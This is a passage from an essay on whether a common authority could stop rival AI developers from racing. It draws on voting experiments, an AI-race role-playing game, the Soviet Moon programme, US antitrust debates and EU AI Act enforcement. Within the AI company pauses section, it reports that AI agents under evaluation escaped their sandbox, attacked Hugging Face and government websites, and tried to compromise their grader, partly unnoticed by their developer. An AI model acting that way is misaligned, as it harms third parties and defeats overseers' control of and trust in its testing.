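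Whatever the motive, one holdout was usually enough to stop the others. Kosfeld and colleagues compare this to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. After the United States withdrew in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he did not think the agreement would succeed without it. Developers in an AI race have even more reason to refuse to go ahead without a holdout, because three careful developers could lose everything to a fourth who wins the race, while three contributors in this game still end up better off than they started.

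### Voting for a fine

This evidence does not show whether an authority works better because it is democratic. Groups that vote for a rule often follow it more closely than groups that have it imposed on them, but that could be because cooperative people vote for rules and would have behaved well anyway. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of voting itself from this selection effect.

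In one experiment, 276 students at Brown University played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with a new partner from the group each round. Two cooperators got 50 points each and two defectors got 40 each. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got 10 and the defector got 60. Cooperation fell from 32% in the first round to 7% in the tenth.

The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would cut the defector's payoff from 60 to 48. The fine turns the game into a difficult stag hunt, because a player does better by cooperating only if they are at least 94% sure that their partner will cooperate too.

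After the vote, the computer decided at random whether to count the votes. If it didn't, it decided at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether there was a fine and whether their own votes had decided it. The table gives the share of students who cooperated in the next round where there was a fine.

| | Group's vote decided | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
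| Voted against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

The bottom row is misleading because groups that adopted the fine by vote contained more of its supporters. The first row avoids this problem because it includes only students who voted for the fine and got it. Whether the fine was adopted by vote or imposed depended only on the computer's random choice and the votes of three strangers, neither of which depends on how cooperative a student is. So the 24-point gap must come from the way the fine was adopted.

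Without a fine, cooperation was below 20% whether or not the vote had decided the outcome. Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that adopted the fine by vote than in groups that rejected it by vote. The researchers estimated that 4 of those points came from the mix of voters, 36 from the fine itself and 14 from the group having chosen it. Among supporters of the fine, the effect of the group's choice lasted through all ten remaining rounds.

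Perhaps a successful vote helps people trust each other when they need to. Dal Bó and colleagues report that learning how the others had voted does not fully explain the effect, but a vote could also make cooperation the obvious thing for everyone to expect. *The Democracy Effect*, a later paper by Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, confirmed the effect in the 2010 data with a different statistical method. It found no effect in a new experiment in which students worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort, which fits this explanation. If trust is the reason, a vote should also matter less when the fine is large enough to make cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does.

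The vote is less encouraging for supporters of democracy, because about 47% of the students voted against a fine that could have made them all better off. Students with higher maths scores were more likely to vote for it. In a review of similar experiments, Dal Bó reports further evidence that support for efficient rules may depend on how well voters understand the situation. An AI race is much harder for voters to understand than the table of four payoffs used in the experiment.

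### Role-playing an AI race

Players of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the AI race, think about superintelligence and China, unlike students who exchange points in an experiment. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's organisers saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. One team plays the US government, another plays China's, and two more play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams choose policies and research projects, which they may keep secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, often with a roll of the dice.

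Most games had 8 to 12 players. The players included staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks, as well as students. In at least 39 games, some players worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so.

Only a few games led to an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity then broke it. When a team was about to deploy such a system, facilitators almost always offered it the option of delaying for safety. No team took that option, although many players knew the risks well and had spent the game telling others about them.

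Secrecy was one of the main obstacles to cooperation. Teams signed agreements in public and continued forbidden research in private, and hacking was so common that a lead could vanish in one turn. Governments often left negotiations until the end, too late to work out how to check compliance. A change of party in the White House could destroy trust that had taken several turns to build. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leading side to stop it from finishing.

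When rivals cooperated, it was usually because a government had nationalised a company or formed a partnership with it. The facilitators thought nationalisation combined with international agreements gave the best chance of a good outcome. This is some support for putting developers under a common authority, but no team in the game plays a world government.

These observations don't come from a controlled experiment, since nobody randomly assigned groups to play with or without a common government. The three facilitators whose recollections the paper reports also helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Some of the patterns come partly from the rules. For example, the designers deliberately made companies outpace governments that don't plan ahead, and after a treaty the facilitator may ask each team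 in secret whether it wants to cheat.

The refusal to delay may also be partly due to the game being about to end. In the Amsterdam experiment, average contributions fell from 15.3 points in round 18 to 11 in round 20, even though players could still form an organisation. People cooperate less when there is no future cooperation to protect. A developer on the verge of superintelligence might also see little reason to keep cooperating, but unlike the players, it would have to live with the consequences.

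### From students to states

The Brown students earned about $25 each. They voted on a fine worth 24 cents, and a successful betrayal gained them 20 cents. A state that expects to dominate the world has much more to gain from betrayal, but also much more to lose from a disaster, so it is hard to say which way the small stakes bias the results.

I worry more that the players were so equal. Everyone started a public goods game with the same number of points, and nobody could become too powerful to punish, as a leading AI developer might. Enforcement in the Amsterdam experiment was also perfect, because the software took the members' points automatically. In another version of the game, members were free to hold back but were certain to be penalized if they did. They took longer to learn, but the results were otherwise similar. These results may not apply to a regulator that misses violations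 or takes bribes.

The benefit of voting seems the least likely to carry over to a world government. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that their findings may be particularly useful for small settings such as villages and firms. Each student cast one of four votes and had to live under the rule. In a democratic world government, billions of people would vote and a few developers would have to obey. An engineer who voted for the law might obey it more willingly. But a company that had lobbied against it would be more like the students who opposed the fine, who cooperated no more when the fine came from a vote than when the computer imposed it.

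### Bearing on the five conditions

The experiments support enforcement most strongly, though participants in the *Science* study and its replication sanctioned one another as equals. The experiments also support a law that covers every developer, and they add a political reason for it, because developers may reject the law if they think even one other developer might remain outside it.

Nearly half of the students voted against a useful rule, which undermines the assumption that a democratic authority will have the right preference. The laboratory experiments can't test detection, because the software records every choice, but the role-playing games suggest that secrecy would be a serious problem. The experiments also can't test whether the authority would be free of internal rivalry, because a computer program has no factions. In the role-playing games, American companies often acted without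 their own government's knowledge.

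## Rival developers under one national government

A computer that collects fines treats all players alike, but a real government often has favourites. If a common authority were enough to make rivals cooperate, we should already see cooperation within countries, where developers share the same laws and leaders. The Soviet Moon programme of the 1960s is a demanding test of this idea, because the state owned every organisation that could build a Moon rocket. The American AI industry of 2025 and 2026 is closer to the case of AI developers under a democratic world government, since it consists of private companies under an elected government.

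### The Soviet Moon programme

State design bureaus, each under a powerful chief designer, developed Soviet rockets. Sergei Korolev's bureau had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, using Valentin Glushko's engines. Vladimir Chelomei and Mikhail Yangel ran competing bureaus and wanted a share of the work in space. The historian Asif Siddiqi (2014) writes in *Fighting Each Other* that the bureaus competed in something like a market, although the state owned both buyers and sellers. Designers exaggerated what their systems could do and promised optimistic schedules. The commission choosing between them knew little about spaceflight and feared the designers' patrons in the Communist Party, so it often approved several proposals for the same job.

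The worst quarrel was over fuel for the N-1, Korolev's giant rocket. Korolev wanted kerosene and liquid oxygen, which lift more for their weight, but the oxygen must be kept extremely cold. Glushko wanted propellants that are toxic but can sit in a rocket for long periods. The armed forces wanted such propellants for their missiles, so Glushko could sell one engine design to two customers. In July 1962 a commission under Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, reviewed the project for two weeks and voted unanimously for Korolev's choice.

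Glushko refused to build the engines anyway. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, invited both men and their wives to his country house to make peace, but failed to reconcile them. The contract went to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft engine designer whose bureau had never flown a rocket engine. Glushko went on attacking the N-1 for years. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* recounts that in 1967 he and Chelomei won approval for a competing Moon rocket, which the government dropped the following year. More than 500 organisations were working on the N-1 at the time.

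By then the leadership had divided the lunar programme itself. A decree of 3 August 1964 committed the country to landing a cosmonaut on the Moon in 1967 or 1968 (Siddiqi 2004, *A secret uncovered*). Korolev got the landing, while Chelomei got the crewed flight around the Moon, with his own spacecraft and rocket. According to NASA's *Challenge to Apollo*, an official named Smirnov later ordered the two designers to work out how to combine their projects, and a minister responded by setting up another commission. In October 1965 Korolev took over the flight around the Moon, but it still had to use Chelomei's rocket.

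All four N-1 launches, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed before the first stage had finished burning. The feud was partly to blame. Most of the facilities at the main test site served Glushko's missile engines, so Kuznetsov got too little equipment and got it late. Nobody tested the complete 30-engine first stage on the ground, but Smithsonian magazine attributes that decision to a shortage of money and time. The Soviet Union also committed to a landing more than three years after the United States, and might well have lost even if its designers had cooperated. However, the magazine considers the chaotic management a bigger cause than the late start, and NASA (2013) also emphasises management, contrasting the competing Soviet efforts with Apollo's unified leadership.

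To explain how an engine designer could defy a dictatorship, Siddiqi points to the prestige that the designers had won with Sputnik, and to the armed forces, which depended on Glushko's engines and had little use for a Moon rocket. He also describes how, in 1962, each side claimed that American engineers were moving toward its preferred propellant, and officials could not tell who was right. Competition with the United States thus made the domestic dispute harder to settle, but didn't start it, since Soviet rocket engineers had already quarreled over propellants in the 1930s.

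The same state had built an atomic bomb without this infighting. That project had almost unlimited resources, the security services supervised it closely, and the bomb designers faced little competition until the late 1950s. Siddiqi considers it the exception in Soviet science. The project suggests that an authority can unite its developers if it cares enough about the result, but a democracy would not want to copy its methods. Soviet leaders could also hold back for the sake of safety. They cancelled a crewed flight around the Moon planned for December 1968 after two uncrewed flights had gone wrong on the way home, although this let the American Apollo 8 get there first.

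### Companies that paused on their own

The bureaus failed at building jointly, whereas American AI companies have mostly discussed easier forms of cooperation. Even these are difficult when a company fears falling behind. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in the 2013 race model similarly takes full precautions only when its lead is wide.

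An accident in July changed the discussion. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, on hacking problems when the agents escaped from their closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading them. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, raised the alarm. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, calls this the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

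OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on Astra, its next model. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company said it had restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September. Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, said in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another OpenAI agent escaped on 20 September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models.

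So a company can stop without a government order and without waiting for its rivals. But these companies had just seen their own systems misbehave, which made the danger hard to ignore and a pause easy to explain to investors. The pauses are weaker evidence about whether a company would give up months of progress because of an accident that hasn't happened yet.

### Amodei's proposal

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models until work on preventing harm could keep up. He worried, as quoted by Common Dreams, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic had long hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to be safest, but Amodei no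 longer thought this was enough.

He proposed three steps. Companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them, with access similar to an employee's. Then the companies would coordinate their pace of development, and finally governments would cooperate across borders. A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic promised to do so. That step is meant to improve detection directly, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested.

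Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, posted that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the right path. Such broad agreement is unusual among people who compete for the same customers, but agreeing in public is easy, as the role-playing games showed.

The second step has a more immediate difficulty. Companies that coordinate how fast they improve their products may be breaking the law.

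### How antitrust law bears on a slowdown

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. In the classic offence, rival firms agree to limit what they produce, so customers pay more for less. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to slow AI development could look like a joint restriction on output or innovation. An existing law on cooperative research gives only partial protection. A company that slows down by itself does not face the same problem, because the ban applies to agreements.

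Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, a French report on the dispute, quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies have weakened their legal position by how they described their plan. Antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output and only later at why the parties made it. Bergmayer thinks the companies should have presented the plan as joint work on safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees. He argues that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law already allows restrictions that support a legitimate joint project.

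The law can turn the stag hunt described earlier into a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, a developer gets 4 from joint restraint, 3 from racing alone and 2 if both race. Suppose the developers can coordinate only by making an agreement, and each expects to lose 1.5 in lawsuits if the joint slowdown goes ahead. Joint restraint is then worth 2.5, while racing against a restrained rival still yields 3, so trust is no longer enough to keep them from racing. Any expected legal cost between 1 and 2 has this effect. If the cost is above 2, the developers would do better if they both raced than if they made the agreement.

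A common government can therefore create the problem that advocates of world government want it to solve. But antitrust law can also protect safety, because it stops companies from agreeing to be equally careless. The European Commission fined a group of car makers about a billion dollars after they had worked together on reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies could make a similar agreement about safety. Roger Alford, another former official of the antitrust division, has warned that an agreement to hold back safety measures could count as manipulation of quality.

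### What officials said about an exemption

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he became suspicious when companies asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Regulation could keep new competitors out, and an exemption would let existing companies stop competing with each other. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules for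 such an important technology. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the request a pretext for building a cartel.

This suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps decide when a model is too dangerous to release also helps decide when its competitors may release theirs. The easiest agreement for the leading companies to reach may be one that requires little of them and keeps smaller rivals out of the market.

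Several people on both sides said ordinary safety work needed no exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks without a waiver. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy under which companies can share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that policy as a useful model for sharing information about threats, but says it probably does not cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

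The government had already withdrawn its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and had not replaced them by July 2026. In October the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance. Companies could therefore probably share a method for controlling a dangerous model, but could not agree to delay building one without legal risk. American law makes it riskier for companies to agree on precautions, supposedly the easier form of cooperation, than to share safety information, at least when the precaution is to slow down.

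### The White House Accord

Only the government could make a slowdown both lawful and compulsory. On 29 September, the heads of the largest AI companies instead signed an accord with President Trump at a White House lunch. Görgen (2026), in the critical commentary *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, sets out the terms that the White House released. The accord encourages companies to adopt internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an external auditor who reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said this committee would be each company's own board of directors.

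Trump called the accord morally binding, but it assigns no public authority to receive the reports or punish a company that ignores them. The Speaker of the House spoke of consequences but didn't specify them. In the worked example, an agreement like this leaves *F* close to zero. It could still help in a stag hunt, but a report that only the company's board reads gives rivals little assurance.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning a private standards body, which they want to launch by early 2027. Among other tasks, it would decide how companies report incidents. Their record is a reason for caution. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Australia's public health system, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that OpenAI's agents had also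 accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the financial regulator, which OpenAI had not noticed.

Members of Congress have proposed firmer rules. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill, would require the largest developers to undergo independent evaluation and report serious incidents promptly. Senators from both parties planned another bill, which would let the government block the release of an unsafe model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 3 September, goes furthest. It would pause advanced development until a new agency had set safety rules, shut down companies that broke the ban, and send individual developers to prison for 20 years. The House went home to campaign for the November elections, and Common Dreams expected no serious action before the new Congress met in January 2027.

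These bills would give the government different powers. Mandatory reports would mostly raise *p*, the chance of catching a violation, and the threat of closure and prison would raise *F*. Neither bill is law, so the companies still face the incentives they had before the accident.

### A government that could stop a model but not the race

American officials had shown in June that they could act quickly without any of these bills. In April, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks, and then released a scaled-back version, Fable 5, to the public. Andrea Miotti, who runs a group that campaigns to keep humans in control of AI, writes in Persuasion that the Trump administration then barred foreign nationals from using the models. It did so through export controls, which restrict what American companies can supply to foreigners, and Anthropic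 had to disable both models.

A national government used powers it already had to take a leading company's most advanced products off the market only weeks after the company released Fable 5, and the company obeyed. This is good evidence that a national government can enforce its decisions on AI developers. Glushko, by contrast, worked for the state and still turned down a job that a government commission had approved.

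The controls are much weaker evidence that the government wanted to restrain the race between developers. It had the means to do so but did not choose to. The administration acted to keep a powerful tool away from foreigners, so the controls restricted who could use Anthropic's models but left the company free to build stronger ones. Anthropic released an upgraded version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Stopping one company also does nothing to slow the others. Two weeks before signing the accord, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

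The episode also makes enforcement look somewhat easier than it would be in a real attempt to stop a race. Everybody can see when a company has switched off a public product, but inspectors would find it harder to establish that a company had stopped training a secret model. The July agents did their damage before the public could buy the main model behind them.

### Whether competition makes AI safer

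Some people think the government is right not to suppress competition. Zuckerberg replied to Amodei that laboratories already have a strong incentive to correct how their models behave, because nobody will buy a dangerous product. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. If customers can choose among models, a company that ignores safety may lose business to one that doesn't.

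Competition can also expose problems. Glushko warned the Soviet government for years that Kuznetsov's engines were bad, and the N-1 did fail. A government with only one developer might never have heard the warning. But Glushko was also promoting a rival engine, and officials without technical knowledge couldn't easily tell valid criticism from self-promotion. An AI regulator that relied on companies to report each other's failings would have the same problem.

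The argument is strongest when a product harms the customer. A hospital will stop using a model that gives bad medical advice, and other hospitals will hear about it. Hugging Face, by contrast, was harmed by OpenAI's internal test of models still in development. Customers had no chance to avoid the product beforehand, and much of the damage fell on someone else. Buyers also cannot punish a company after a disaster that destroys the market. Pressure from customers can also favour speed. According to a New York Times report that Görgen cites, OpenAI employees warned months before the attack that nobody was properly monitoring the new models during tests, and were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

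A sensible policy might therefore set a minimum safety standard and keep companies competing to exceed it. The two can work together, as in the car makers' case, where the law set a standard and competition authorities punished the firms for agreeing not to exceed it. For AI, the United States so far has competition law but little law setting a minimum for safety.

### Wang's essay of 22 November

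Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Zuckerberg's Meta, wrote on 22 November that superintelligence was arriving and that people's choices over the next year would matter greatly. He had been impressed by a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, that an Anthropic mathematician produced with Claude. Wang expects AI to automate its own research, and finds it hard to imagine that people could control a system that improves itself without limits. He criticised others in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that a good outcome probably requires "the whole industry taking meaningfully different actions".

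Wang did not say what Meta would do if the rest of the industry carried on. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that the essay contained no promise to slow down and no call for the government to step in. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces Wang's reply to his critics, in which he said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and played a leading part in the White House Accord. He added that Zuckerberg had asked all labs, including Meta's, to devote most of their computing power to serving people and only a small part to AI that improves itself.

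The delay is the most persuasive item on this list, because Meta gave up something while its competitors continued. The request about computing power would be valuable if companies kept to it, but outsiders cannot easily see how a company divides its computers between customers and research. The request also depends on what everybody else does. It sounds like it comes from a stag hunt player who would like to cooperate but doesn't want to go first, though an executive who only wanted to appear responsible could make the same request.

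### How much of the race comes from abroad

Supporters of world government could reply that these cases are an unfair test. The Soviet designers worked under one government and the American companies under another, but each government had a foreign rival. Perhaps developers under one national government keep racing only because their country is racing another, which a world government would end.

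An authority with no foreign rival would probably find it easier to prefer restraint, because it would not have to heed the argument that a rival will get ahead. In the United States, one of the most common arguments against slowing down is that China would build superintelligence first, and companies use it with regulators. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that American firms invoke national security and competition with China to justify their deals, and that the official then in charge of antitrust wanted America to be a giant in AI. The Soviet designers had invoked the United States in much the same way.

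The companies' reasons for racing look more commercial. Amodei blamed commercial incentives for the danger of a race to the bottom. OpenAI and Anthropic both prepared in 2026 to go public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, and their closest competitors are other American companies. A world government would not make investors more patient. The president's motives may also be partly domestic. Common Dreams attributes his opposition to a slowdown to AI's effect on the stock market. This is a critic's guess, but a world government could face the same pressure because its voters would also have savings.

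In the prisoner's dilemma from the worked example, a developer gains 1 more by racing than by restraint. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.3 of this gain comes from rivalry between countries, through military contracts and political favour, and the other 0.7 from customers and investors. Uniting the countries under one government removes the 0.3. Each developer still gains 0.7 by racing, so both still race, but the expected fine needed to stop them falls from just over 1 to just over 0.7. Union alone would end the race only if the part of the gain that comes from rivalry between countries were at least as large as the whole gain.

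Foreign rivalry played a very large part in the Moon race. Khrushchev approved the Soviet landing to beat Apollo, and there was no private market for trips to the Moon. Without the United States, the Soviet designers would still have disliked each other, but they would have had far less money to compete for. AI has hundreds of millions of potential customers, so it would attract money even in a united world.

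A foreign rival can also make domestic competitors cooperate. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. They were cooperating to protect their products, not to slow down AI development. A world government would remove both this reason to cooperate and the pressure to beat a foreign rival, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

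### Bearing on the five conditions

Neither case met the condition of no internal rivalry. Korolev and Glushko remained rivals under state ownership, as the AI companies have under a shared constitution. The bomb project is an exception, but it depended on secrecy and police supervision that a democratic government should not have.

The Soviet government had authority over every Soviet designer, and the US government over every major American laboratory, so lack of reach was not the problem in either country. This suggests that reach is of limited use without the other conditions. A national case can't test what would happen if no serious developer anywhere in the world were outside the authority.

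The Fable 5 suspension is the best evidence that a government can enforce rules on AI developers, but Glushko's refusal shows that an authority can become too dependent on a developer to punish it. A government that relied on one company's AI for its defence could be in the same position. Its ability to detect violations also seems weak, since OpenAI missed some of what its own agents did and a government would usually know less than the company.

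Neither case supports the assumption that an authority will prefer restraint. Soviet leaders paid rival designers to duplicate each other's work, and American leaders stopped an AI model for national security reasons but did not intervene in the race between developers. A world government would have no foreign enemies, so it might prefer restraint. But to restrain developers, it would still have to choose safety over growth when the companies and many voters wanted growth.

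## The European Union as an authority above states

The European Union (EU) is the nearest existing example of an authority above states. Unlike the Soviet and American governments, which each ruled a single country, it makes laws for 27 countries, including any whose government voted against them. It is partly democratic. Citizens elect the European Parliament, ministers from the national governments sit in the Council, and most laws need the approval of both. Voters have less influence over the European Commission, which proposes laws and enforces many of them. National leaders nominate its president, and Parliament approves the Commission as a whole and can dismiss it with a two-thirds majority.

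The EU still lacks much of what a world government would need. It has no army, relies on national authorities to collect fines from companies that refuse to pay, and has to let members leave. The United Kingdom left in 2020, which put DeepMind, then probably the EU's leading AI laboratory, outside the union.

### How the AI Act came to bind 27 states

Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act in 2024, partly to improve the single market in which European firms trade. No state can veto such a law. The Council can pass it if 15 of the 27 states, containing 65% of the population, vote in favour. Blocking it takes at least four states with more than 35% of the population. The Act is a European regulation and applies in every member state, as the law firm CMS notes, whereas a treaty binds only the countries that choose to join it.

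*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes how the EU divides enforcement between national authorities and the European Commission. National authorities enforce most of the rules on particular uses of AI, such as "high-risk" systems for recruitment or medical devices. The Commission alone, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. If a model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, its provider must also evaluate the model and assess that risk. These rules cover any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever its headquarters are. They do not cover AI that states use only for military or national security purposes.

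The central part of this system has been quicker to set up than the national part. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, but by March 2026 the Commission had listed contact points for only eight of the 27. A world federation that left enforcement to its members could face similar delays, and some members might delay on purpose to help their own developers.

### National companies and foreign competition

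The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act had no rules for foundation models, the large models on which developers build chatbots and other products. After ChatGPT appeared, Parliament wanted to add some. In November 2023, with the negotiations nearly over, the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules on these models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead, at first without sanctions. The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, so they needed only one more state to block the entire Act.

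France hoped Mistral AI would catch up with OpenAI and Google, and Germany hoped the same of Aleph Alpha. Both companies lobbied against the rules, and Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. The companies' supporters argued that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on American AI. Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, before the Act became law.

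The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document the model, but only providers of models with systemic risk have the heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. GPT-4 was probably above this threshold, and Mistral's models at the time were probably below it. Companies could also use a code of practice to show that they were complying, which preserved part of what the three governments had asked for. Ambassadors from all 27 states then backed the text.

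So the governments with national companies to protect got weaker rules, though not everything they wanted, and they were bound by the result. France could have stayed out of a treaty.

Companies kept lobbying after the Act became law. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause because they feared for Europe's competitiveness. The Commission proposed a partial delay that November, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as toys and lifts, have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

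According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and that states were slow to set up their authorities. The missing contact points make this believable. But a government that feared losing ground to foreign competitors would have welcomed the same excuse, and we can't tell from the delay alone which reason mattered more.

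Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay didn't affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. This may be because the delayed rules fall on thousands of European firms that use AI in hiring or put it in machines, while most of the developers with the riskiest models are American. In 2023, when France and Germany expected to have leading developers of their own, they fought hardest against the rules on models. The EU may be willing to regulate frontier AI partly because it has so few frontier developers. Under a world government, every developer would be local to some voters and politicians.

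### What the Commission can do to a developer

The rules on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations for the first year. It gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model if it lacks the information to judge whether the provider is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to do the testing. A panel of 60 independent scientists can prompt an investigation by raising an alert.

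Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw it from the market. If the provider ignores the request, the Commission can fine it under *Article 101* up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' revenue. If the Commission caught half of all violations, the expected fine would be at most five or six days' revenue. A company that could release its next model a month earlier by skipping a precaution might accept that fine, so *pF* in the worked example could well be too small. By comparison, The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports a maximum of 7% of turnover or €35 million for breaking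 the Act's ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual nudes.

The power to take a model off the market is a bigger threat than a fine. A company that earns 20% of its revenue in Europe would lose almost seven times the maximum fine if it lost the European market for a year. But withdrawing the model would also cut off every European hospital and business that used it, so the Commission might hesitate if much of the economy depended on it.

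### Who signed the Code, and what they promised

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it gives a company a simpler way to show that it obeys the Act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show this some other way.

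The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and both of the European companies that had lobbied in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Three of the main Chinese developers, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, were not on the list. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

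xAI's partial signature suggests that it helps to keep separate issues separate. If the Code had been a single package, a company's objections to the copyright rules might have kept it out of the safety rules too.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. They must write a framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards for each level. Before putting a model on the market, they must assess its risks and send the AI Office a report. The report must justify the release and outline how they plan to develop the model over the next six months. Providers must also give independent evaluators access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings.

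The most demanding promise is to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, but it was still a signatory in September 2026 and so remained committed to this rule. The rule's strictness depends largely on what counts as acceptable, and each company proposes its own criteria and has to justify them to the AI Office. In terms of the race model, developers propose their own minimum safety level.

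A developer outside the Code can also reduce signatories' duties by giving away a powerful model. Signatories don't have to protect a model against theft if someone has already released a more capable one for anyone to download. This exemption is reasonable, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office began with a small staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people, and McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, put it at 38. Pour Demain, a European policy group, has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

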